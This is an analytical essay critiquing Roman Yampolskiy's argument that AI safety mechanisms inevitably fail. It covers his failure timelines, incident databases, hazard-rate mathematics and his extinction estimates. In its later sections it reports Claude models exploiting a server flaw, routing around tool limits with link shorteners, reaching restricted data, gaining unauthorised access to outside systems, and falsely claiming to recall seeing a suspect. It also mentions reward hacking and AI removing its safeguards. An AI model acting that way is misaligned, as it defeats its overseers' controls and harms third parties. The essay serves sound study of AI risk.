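# Roman Yampolskiy's argument that AI safety failures are inevitable

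## What does Yampolskiy claim, and how did the claim develop?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that every AI system and every safeguard around it eventually fails, and that a single failure of a sufficiently capable system could be final for humanity. He came to the subject from computer security. He told the podcast Triggernometry that his doctoral work was on the safety of online casinos (transcribed by Singju Post, 2026). Poker-playing programs had just begun to appear on casino sites, and detection methods did not always keep pace as the programs improved.

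He also has a fair claim to having named the field. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, date his phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and its short form "AI Safety", to 2010, but note that another author used "Safe AI" in 1995. The co-author is evidently a joke. M. S. Spellchecker has a Microsoft address and the email name "msspell", the acknowledgements refer to a single "author", and the 2019 journal version lists only Yampolskiy.

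His argument depends on a distinction between kinds of AI. Narrow AI is built for one domain and cannot switch to another without substantial redesign. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform across many domains, much as one person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after a little instruction. A superintelligence would be more capable than any human in practically every domain. In recent interviews he often calls this "general superintelligence" because he does not object to a program that beats everyone at protein folding and does nothing else. In *Future with AI*, slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, Yampolskiy (2023) described the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own.

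### Three claims that run together

His writing contains three claims of very different strength, and he often slides from one to another within a paragraph:

- **Claim A:** any AI built to do a task will sometimes fail at it.
- **Claim B:** any safety mechanism will eventually break, or something will get past it.
- **Claim C:** nobody can control a superintelligence, so building one leads almost surely to catastrophe.

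Claim A comes from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, who listed AI failures since 1959 and generalised from them: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Yampolskiy grants that this may seem trivial, but he values it as a forecasting tool. For example, it predicts that software that writes jokes will sometimes not be funny, and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. These failures need not hurt anyone, and the list includes a champion-level Go program that lost a game. Mind Matters (2020) later published the list for general readers.

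Claim B appears in the same paper as the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which Yampolskiy had downgraded to a "Thesis" by 2019. He holds that all safety mechanisms are temporary. A safety mechanism here is anything meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within acceptable limits, such as confinement in an isolated computing environment, a shut-off switch, or values that developers train into the system.

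Claim C came later, at least in its confident form. In 2016 he already wrote that the steps towards a friendly AI are "simply impossible", but he allowed that engineers might end up with a "probabilistically safe" system, that AGI might be impossible to build, or that the first AGI might, by luck, be neutral towards humans. He warned that a single failure of a superintelligence "may" cause a catastrophe without a chance of recovery. Eight years later he no longer allowed for such possibilities. Courthouse News, in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, quoted him as writing that people will never find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist."

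A and B do not imply C, because people can repair a system that fails and carry on, as they do with aircraft and locks. To conclude that catastrophe will follow, Yampolskiy must also assume that nobody could repair a superintelligence after its first serious failure, and that a superintelligence outside human control would do something terrible. He stated the first assumption in 2016, when he wrote that a security engineer whose system fails gets another try, but the builder of an AGI gets only one.

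The second premise is weaker, and he has not always insisted on it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he acknowledged that losing control need not mean an existential catastrophe, that is, extinction or a loss from which humanity could never recover. He told Courthouse News that catastrophe from uncontrollable AI was not guaranteed "but very likely", since most non-human agents would not share human values by default. On Triggernometry he suggested that a superintelligence might cool the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and people would freeze as a side effect. He added that such scenarios were hypotheticals "not grounded in anything". His point was only that the system would have no built-in concern for human survival, which is a reason to be afraid but not enough to support "almost surely".

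In conversation, Yampolskiy tends to merge the two halves of claim C. In an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026), recorded on 1 September 2026, he was asked about his estimate that extinction is about 99% likely. He said the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". By his own account, then, he uses the number to express that control is impossible, with the deaths following later, though listeners take it as the probability of everyone dying.

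The comparison Yampolskiy now favours merges all three claims. He told Triggernometry that safe superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety device", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to make zero mistakes for ever, whoever built it and however they changed it, and one mistake could be the last. But "mistake" has three senses here. A wrong answer is a mistake in the sense of claim A. It becomes a breach, as in claim B, only if it gets past a safeguard. Most breaches of most systems are survivable, so a mistake that could be the last is a third kind.

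### From the 2016 paper to the 2024 book

Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that it took him "almost a decade" to realise that he was not going to control "god-like super machines", though in hindsight he thought common sense should have been enough. He was persuaded by going through the tools that control would require and concluding that each was impossible. His publications fit that account fairly well.

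The early texts are mostly about A and B. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019) reworked the 2016 paper for the journal *Foresight* and presented it as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. The new version kept the warning about a single unrecoverable failure, still qualified with "may".

In 2020 Yampolskiy turned to impossibility results. In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he claimed to have proved that nobody can predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The preprint of *On Controllability of AI* followed within weeks. In its abstract he stated that nobody has formally established that humans can control AGI or superintelligence. He also made the stronger claim that evidence from several fields indicates that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled".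 Even this claim can be read modestly, because a lack of full control need not be catastrophic, as with parents and their children.

Yampolskiy kept both statements in the journal version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*. Yet in September 2023 he still presented the matter to Kentucky legislators as a question, with a slide on whether the control problem is solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable or undecidable. Perhaps he was being tactful towards politicians, but the wording is also consistent with having strong arguments and no proof.

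The fullest statement of the case is *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), a book of 264 pages and thirteen chapters. After an introduction, the chapters take up, in this order:

- unpredictability
- unexplainability and incomprehensibility (whether an AI can account for its decisions, and whether people could follow the account)
- unverifiability (whether anyone can prove that a system meets a precise written specification)
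- unownability (whether anyone can own an advanced AI)
- uncontrollability

The order makes sense as an argument. Yampolskiy's 2023 slides listed prediction, explanation and verification among the "tools for controllability", and he tries to rule these out before the chapter on control. Chapters on pathways to danger and on accidents come next. The remaining chapters are less closely related to the thesis. They cover personhood, consciousness, "personal universes", the difference between human intelligence and AGI, and scepticism about AI risk.

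Much of the book's material had appeared before. Its chapter on unpredictability has the same subject as the 2020 article, and its chapter on control has the same subject as the controllability paper. Yampolskiy had published papers on unverifiability and on pathways to dangerous AI in 2016, and the chapter on accidents revisits the subject of the failure lists. The passages that Courthouse News quoted from the book match the 2020 preprint almost word for word. The preprint, the journal article and the book repeat one argument for claim C, so they are not independent support for it.

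The book's central argument is about the burden of proof. Yampolskiy writes that many researchers assume the control problem has a solution, though there is "no evidence for that, no proof" (quoted in his publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*), and that they should show it is solvable before they set out to build a controlled AI. This is a reasonable rule for dangerous technology, and regulators already require drug companies to show that a drug is safe. But placing the burden of proof on these researchers doesn't establish that control is impossible. He seems to see this in places, since he also writes that a proof of "solvability or non-solvability" would be the most important proof ever, which suggests he didn't think he already had one. Yet in the same book he flatly asserts that no safe design exists. By September 2026 he was calling uncontrollability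 "an impossibility result" and said he was publishing further proofs to convince the unconvinced.

In a much-quoted sentence, Yampolskiy writes of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Elsewhere in the publisher's announcement, he identifies the almost guaranteed event as the development of superintelligence, so he is describing the catastrophe here as possible rather than nearly certain.

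The book seems to have few substantial independent reviews. The publisher's page carries praise from the physicist Max Tegmark, the writer James Barrat and the philosopher Marcus Arvan, but the publisher selected these endorsements, so they are weak evidence of how critics received the book. Some of the press coverage, such as Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?*, drew directly on the announcement. A more telling reaction came earlier, from people who already worried about AI. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, summarised the controllability paper for LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk. According to an editorial note on the summary, a reader named Linda expected the post to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work and was unsurprised that one comment had more upvotes than the post. The general public has been much keener.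 Holistic News reported in *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* that his interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* had millions of views.

### What he wants done

His policy advice has changed at least as much as his diagnosis. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way for a strategy of "Don't ever build them" to succeed. He argued that computing hardware was getting cheaper, that the first AGI might come out of a garage, as Apple had, and that forcing everyone to accept Amish-style limits on technology was neither practical nor desirable. He recommended narrow AI instead, which he believed could deliver most of the conceivable benefits. The most restraint he hoped for was that researchers who understood the danger would slow down, as some had with biological weapons and human cloning.

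By the time of *On Controllability of AI*, he wanted the options to include limited moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI. He also called for more safety research, writing that perfectly safe AI may never come but that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". This treats safety as a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a superintelligence is either under control or it isn't.

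His position in 2024 is harder to determine. He had signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The publisher's announcement of the book opens by saying that, without proof of control, AI "should not be developed", and Courthouse News reported that he wanted everyone to stop. Both statements paraphrase him rather than quote him. The announcement also repeats the milder lines about moratoriums and about effort making AI safer, and adds practical demands that AI systems be easy to understand, open to modification and limits, and equipped with "undo" options.

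Yampolskiy was blunter in his 2026 interviews. In April he told Triggernometry that the United States and China "could and should" agree not to build superintelligence. In June VladTV, introducing its interview *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, described him as wanting a moratorium on certain forms of superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist. On 1 September he told The Great Simplification: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." A moratorium until someone demonstrates control follows from the burden-of-proof argument alone, so even someone who thinks the control problem may well be solvable can support it. A permanent ban makes sense only if claim C is true, because otherwise there would be some discovery that should end it.

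He has also stopped regarding a ban as hopeless. "Not doing things is very easy," he told Hagens. One likely reason is that people still cannot build the most powerful AI systems in a garage. He now says that only the United States and China can train them, and that leaders in both countries should want to stop, since whoever creates something more capable than all humans combined is no longer in charge. He thinks there is little time to persuade them, because AI systems may begin runaway self-improvement around 2027.

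Yampolskiy's preference for narrow AI has not changed in ten years. His test is roughly whether people can list in advance what might go wrong. Developers of a flight scheduler can check that no flight departs after the date the passenger needs to arrive, but nobody can write such checks for a system that invents new physics. A ban based on this test would require someone to tell the two kinds of project apart, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker called an open problem of fundamental importance. His current advice is to train each system for a single job, such as protein folding, and not on all available data. By claim A, those tools will fail too. *On Controllability of AI* nonetheless maintained that people can make narrow AI safe. The two statements are compatible only if "safe" means that the failures are bearable, so that people lose money or, at worst, some die, but the engineers can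 try again.

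## What do his lists of past AI failures show?

Yampolskiy's main evidence for claim A, that any AI built for a task will sometimes fail at it, is a list. The 2016 timeline by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker has 16 entries from the years 1959 to 2016, and ten of them date from 2015 and 2016. Among the entries are:

- **1959:** the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, failed to solve real-world problems.
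- **1983:** a Soviet early-warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening.
- **2015:** image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas.
- **2016:** Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, became abusive.

Yampolskiy uses "AI failure" to mean any occasion when an AI performs below an acceptable level. His timeline includes only failures of the intelligence a system was supposed to have, and only the first case of each kind. He excluded failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts, but he applied these rules loosely. For example, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, later attributed one entry, the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", partly to malicious trading.

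Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divide the causes of AI failures into mistakes in learning and mistakes in performance. In the first group, a system learns something that only correlates with what its designers wanted. In a much-cited example, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs. Other systems found ways to collect rewards without doing the job, such as pausing a game to avoid losing it. Mistakes in performance happen after training, when a system misreads a command or meets a situation it cannot handle.

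The 2019 version of the timeline covers 1958 to 2018 and has several dozen entries, according to Scott and Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy had predicted from the shorter list that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious, and he kept that forecast.

### From the list to a forecast

The list adds little support to the rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Most people already believe that software with some error rate will make an error with enough use, and a collection of failures can't show that every system fails, because it leaves out any that didn't. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a possible counterexample in their 2016 paper. They list among AI's achievements that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. Such a program could still crash, or its hardware could break, but under the timeline's rules those would not be failures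 of intelligence.

"Eventually" is also vague. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) quote a remark from the accident literature that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because some systems will go out of service long before the expected accident.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker offered eight sample predictions to show that the rule was useful. None has a deadline or a number, so they are all hard to prove wrong. The prediction that computer-generated virtual worlds "may not be compelling" can't be wrong. The prediction that a Mars robot would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater is more definite, but a robot that avoided craters for fifty years would not refute it.

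Two of the predictions have more content. One was that software for screening job applicants would be systematically biased and therefore hire low performers. Scott and Yampolskiy report that Amazon's hiring AI was sexist, which confirms the first half, but they give no evidence about how well the people it favoured did their jobs. The other was that AI doctors would make misdiagnoses that human doctors would not. Scott and Yampolskiy cite IBM's Watson, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments. This is close to the prediction, but recommending a bad treatment isn't the same as making a wrong diagnosis, and a human doctor might have made the same choice.

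Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that both AI failures and deliberate, malevolent incidents would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AIs' capability. If they were right, records of incidents since 2016 should show this increase.

### Sorting the failures

Before counting failures, it helps to know which ones are alike. Yampolskiy has worked on three classification schemes, and Tay shows how they differ.

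*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI can become dangerous into eight types, according to when the danger arises and what causes it. The table gives one of his examples for each type.

| | On purpose | By mistake | From the environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An insider sabotages the code | Designers give the system the wrong goals | People extract a complete AI from an alien signal | A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals |
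| **After deployment** | Hackers reverse the goal of an AI that should cure cancer | The system misunderstands a command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly | A superhuman system removes its own safeguards |

Tay fits two of these cells. If users deliberately taught it abuse, it belongs under "on purpose, after deployment", where Yampolskiy puts cases of people feeding false information to an AI. But he puts a very similar case, the swearing that Watson picked up from bad data, under "independently, after deployment". He acknowledges that most problems could go in several categories. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for classifying them by cause.

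In the same paper, Yampolskiy argues that the most dangerous AI, and the hardest to defend against, is one that someone makes malevolent on purpose. The timeline omits such cases because its rules exclude deliberate causes.

Scott and Yampolskiy were more interested in how to choose a response. They coded each failure by its consequences, how far anyone intended it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and when in the product's life the fault was introduced. They coded Tay as a social harm to a community, accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced at the concept or design stage. They define "accidental" as meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. That seems generous to a company that let a program learn from whatever strangers on Twitter wrote to it. "Negligent", their term for a failure that someone could have foreseen, seems more accurate. They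 concede that such judgements are partly subjective.

Williams and Yampolskiy wanted a way to assess a system before it fails, so they combined normal accident theory with high reliability theory. Normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. High reliability theory studies organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. Their guide therefore covers both the AI and the system around it. It asks how quickly the AI's output takes effect, whether operators can see and correct a problem, how much damage an enemy could do with the AI's controls, and how tightly coupled and complex the system is.

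They did not rate Tay, but anyone can apply their tables to it. Tay exchanged messages with many users but controlled nothing else, so its coupling could be rated medium. If its interactions are rated complex, the risk of a system accident is high. The potential damage is low, because a chatbot uses little energy and, on a middling estimate, its makers understood the technology fairly well for the scale of its use. These ratings match what happened, since the failure was likely and not very harmful. The timeline, by contrast, gives a lost game of Go and a fatal car crash one entry each.

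But even careful raters can underestimate the damage. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner's movements could cost at most about $200. They later added a note that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics.

### What the timeline leaves out

The timeline is too small and selective to show the "exponential trend" that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe. It has no entries between 1983 and 2010. Scott and Yampolskiy later found failures from that period, including simulated creatures from 1994 that twitched to gain extra energy and robots in a 2005 video game that wiggled up walls instead of walking round them. So the gap reflects where the compilers looked. They relied heavily on press and web reports, which were far more plentiful for 2015 than for 1995. They also recorded only the first case of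 each kind of failure, so the timeline could at best show that new kinds were appearing faster.

The more basic problem is that nobody counted the systems in use. Suppose that people use AI a million times in one year and 100 of those uses end in an incident. Some years later they use it 100 million times, and 1,000 uses end in an incident:

- Incidents have risen tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.
- Use has risen a hundredfold, from 1 million to 100 million.
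- The rate has fallen from 100 incidents per million uses to 10.

If AI use grew 100-fold while each use became ten times safer, a chart of incidents would suggest that AI had become ten times more dangerous. For aviation, McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, cites a calculation that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No comparable rate exists for AI as a whole.

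The total number of failures matters as well as the rate. In the example, ten times as many people suffer an incident even though the rate is lower. The total would matter even more if any single failure could end humanity, as Yampolskiy believes a failure of superintelligence could. But people survived and wrote about every failure on his lists, so the lists cannot show how likely such a failure is.

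Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also count an AI's failure whether or not the larger system failed. In 1983 the early-warning computer was wrong, but the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and no missiles were launched, so the computer and the officer together got the right answer. This is an argument for keeping a person between an AI and any irreversible action, provided the person has time to think. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an automated stock trading system can seem normal and then fail catastrophically before its operators notice anything wrong.

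### The record since 2016

Others have since built more systematic records. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Sean McGregor developed it with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. Yampolskiy contributed incidents to it. McGregor thanks him first among the people who submitted incidents, and cites him for Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos to children, a failure already on the 2016 timeline.

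The database's annual totals have risen fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figure had stayed under 100 a year until 2022. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, compared with 101 in Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025.

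Additions to the database are a poor guide to how often AI fails, and Atherton warns against using them that way. Some concern events from years earlier. The latest batch includes a large cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and went back through earlier local press coverage. Stanford HAI adds that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

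The database also differs from Yampolskiy's timeline in what it counts. It includes a scam that uses a cloned voice but not a joke that falls flat, because the joke harms nobody. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some malicious intent in only eight. In Atherton's latest batch, 64 of the 148 entries are in the groups for scams and impersonation, political influence operations, and synthetic sexual imagery. Most cases in these groups involve people misusing AI that works as intended. Such cases fit Yampolskiy's forecast of more deliberate incidents, but they are not evidence that an AI designed to do X fails to do X.

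The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a second record. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. However, the OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", though it described the share as stable in the summary of a talk on the monitor. Either way, incidents have not been growing faster than news about AI, so much of the rise may come from the press paying AI more attention. The share of news is also not a failure rate, since more stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any system safer.

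A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer, since it starts from a sample of organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of them reported an AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey leaves out China and doesn't show how much each organisation used AI. Use was spreading, though. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, reports from the same edition of the AI Index that 88% of organisations had adopted AI and that generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years.

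Reported incidents have therefore become much more frequent, as Yampolskiy forecast. It is unknown whether AI fails more often per use, and all these figures are compatible with a falling failure rate.

### Have failures become more severe?

The evidence on severity is weaker and doesn't establish a general rise. On the 2016 timeline, the failure that could have killed the most people was the false nuclear alarm, one of the oldest entries. Later entries include two deaths, one involving a factory robot and the other a self-driving car, and several embarrassments. Some incidents in Atherton's latest batch are more serious than most on that list. Google's earthquake alerts reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Reports also implicate a purportedly AI-enabled targeting system in a deadly American strike on an Iranian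 primary school in February 2026. These cases are too few to show a trend, especially since it's disputed how much the AI contributed.

The clearest change is in what AI systems are able to do when they fail. Tay could only write offensive messages, whereas current AI agents can act on other people's computers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by the company's Claude models:

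- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area".

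Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. The company was judging its own product, but nothing in the four categories suggests great harm. The cases still matter for Yampolskiy's argument because a model that gets around the limits on its own tools has bypassed a safeguard, though a minor one. That is closer to claim B than a Go program losing a game.

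The earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Unusually, these failures can be expressed as rates, but the rates depend heavily on which tests or transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three cases in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed that Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. After it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it had four cases, or one in 120 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave one model, Claude Mythos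 5, a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five. These figures suggest that the risk depends heavily on what a model can reach and which safeguards are on. They do not show a rising failure rate, because the tests and the behaviour they counted were different.

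## Does every safety mechanism fail if one waits long enough?

Yampolskiy's evidence for claim B, that any safety mechanism will eventually break or something will get past it, comes from the history of security. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker name about twenty kinds of protection that people have defeated, from locks, bank vaults and high-security prisons to passwords, cryptographic protocols and academic peer review. They say that in thousands of years not one has lasted. The argument then runs:

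1. No protection has ever held for good.
2. So every security system eventually fails. "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."
3. After an ordinary breach, people recover and try again. With a superintelligence they would get only one chance.
4. So the safeguards on a superintelligence must never fail, which is impossible if every security system eventually does.

Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to keep that number at zero.

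Yampolskiy's Fundamental Thesis of Security is that every security system eventually fails. He was right to stop calling it a theorem, because it generalises from cases and has no proof. The cases also support it less than they seem to, because they show that many kinds of protection have failed somewhere, not that every individual system eventually fails. People have picked locks, for example, but most locks are probably discarded without ever having been picked.

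The thesis also becomes impossible to refute if the reply to every working safeguard is "just wait longer", since a vault that nobody has robbed in 200 years might still be robbed tomorrow. Cormac Herley, whose paper Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. This partly supports Yampolskiy, because no period of good behaviour could prove that a safeguard is permanent. But the lack of proof doesn't justify certainty that the safeguard will fail.

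### The mathematics of waiting

Suppose a safeguard has a hazard rate of h per year. This means that if it has lasted until the start of a year, it has probability h of failing during that year. If h stays constant, the probability that it fails within n years is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

If a safety mechanism has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. So the claim that every safety mechanism fails if one waits long enough is correct when the yearly risk is constant.

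But the hazard may change from year to year. The chance of never failing is then the infinite product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. Unless failure is certain in some year, this product is zero only if the yearly hazards add up to infinity. The table shows four invented cases, each with a hazard of 1% in the first year.

| Yearly hazard | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 100 years | Failure ever |
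|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a tenth each year | 15% | Certain | Certain |
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 63% | Certain |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%…) | 3% | 5% | Certain |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If a safeguard's annual chance of failure starts at 1% and halves each year, it has a 98% chance of lasting forever. The thesis that every safety mechanism eventually fails is therefore false unless something rules out such safeguards. Even certain failure may not matter if it is likely to take long enough. If the annual chance of failure is instead 1% divided by the number of the year, the safeguard is sure to fail eventually, but the probability that it has failed takes roughly 10^30 years to reach one half, compared with the universe's age of about 10^10 years.

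In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that offers a better test than Yampolskiy's own thesis. The passage describes what an impossibility proof would have to establish. One version is that no AI could modify itself many times with its goals knowably stable and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". A hazard that halves each year would keep the total bounded in this way, and the history of locks doesn't show that this is impossible.

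### Would the hazard rise or fall?

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy gave several reasons to expect the risk of failure to persist or rise over time. He expects advanced AI systems to keep learning and eventually to rewrite their own code. Developers can check fixed code once, but any rewrite might remove a property they had checked. Learning might also change a system's goals, much as people from religious families sometimes read new books and lose their faith. A system could also behave well for a decade while gathering resources and making backups, so its good record would be poor evidence that it would remain safe.

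Malicious users are another reason, because defenders have to protect everything but "attackers only need to find one exploit". He also thinks safety research scales badly, since ten times the computing power gives a better model, but ten times the funding doesn't give a safety organisation ten times the results.

In ordinary security, the hazard falls over time if patches remove more weaknesses than they add. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that no protection is final and recommends a cycle of finding evidence of a weakness, patching the system and its defences, and looking for the next weakness. Self-modification might even lower the hazard. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could in principle improve itself while reliably keeping the preferences its programmers chose, in which case most of the danger would come early.

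Patching works only if people survive the failure that reveals the weakness and then act on it. Yampolskiy doubts they would act. He told Fridman that small AI accidents work like vaccines. If twelve people die, everyone else is still here and research continues.

Some recent evidence bears on whether the hazard is rising or falling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate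 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

AI companies are working to remove the limits that keep the risk low, which makes a falling hazard harder to expect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task models complete half the time, measured in skilled-human time, is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk low but thought that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Developers can't count on gradual change either, since Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

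The misalignment review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, although the reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They did not estimate a hazard rate. Their finding suggests that the hazard will rise over the next few years unless safeguards improve quickly, but it is not evidence that the yearly hazards would add up to infinity in the long run, as the thesis requires.

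### The 99.9% estimate

News outlets have published different figures for Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Business Insider reported that he told Fridman the chance was 99.9% within the next hundred years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99%, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999%.

He gives no such estimate in the interview. Fridman introduces him as someone who puts the figure at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman asks for the probability directly, Yampolskiy asks about the timeframe. Fridman suggests a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replies with his perpetual motion comparison, this time calling it a "perpetual safety machine". He takes Fridman to be asking for the chance that people create the most complex software ever, on the first try, with zero bugs, and that it stays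 that way for a century or more. He mentions "99.9" only when discussing verification, where he says more resources can bring confidence in a system to 99.9% and beyond, but never to 100%. In 2026 he did explain a figure of about 99% as his own, so the press probably describes his outlook correctly, even if it doesn't report his words accurately.

Taken literally, a probability of 99.9% within a hundred years implies a constant hazard of about 6.7% a year. This is like humanity having to win a coin toss every ten years, ten times in a row. The 99.99% figure corresponds to about 8.8% a year.

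Nothing in the interview supports a rate of this size. Yampolskiy comes closest to a calculation when he remarks that a system might make a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That comes to about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance of a fatal error would have to be less than about one in 3 × 10^20 per decision. This seemingly unattainable threshold depends on the assumption that every decision carries the same, independent risk. But a program that handles a situation correctly will usually do so again, and most decisions, such as choosing the next word in a recipe, couldn't kill anyone.

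"Zero bugs" is too strict for the same reason. Banks and airlines run on software with bugs, and few of those bugs are disastrous. Yampolskiy also assumes what he needs to show when he makes the perpetual motion comparison. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because of a well-tested law, the conservation of energy. No comparable law rules out a small total risk from a superintelligence, though he looks for one in results on the limits of verification and prediction.

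### When would a failure be final?

Engineers usually put several safeguards in a row, so the failure of one need not cause a catastrophe. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10% of dangerous situations, independently of one another. All three then fail together in only 0.1% of those situations. But if a shared weakness defeats all of them at once in 1% of situations, the combined failure rate rises to about 1.1%, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help.

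A superintelligence might exploit such a weakness if it could outthink the people who design and monitor every layer. Yampolskiy told Fridman that guardrails are like a fence, which someone can tunnel under, climb over or walk around. Anthropic's report has the same weakness. In it, Anthropic makes a layered argument that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder kinds. But if a model had severe misalignment that nobody knew about, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

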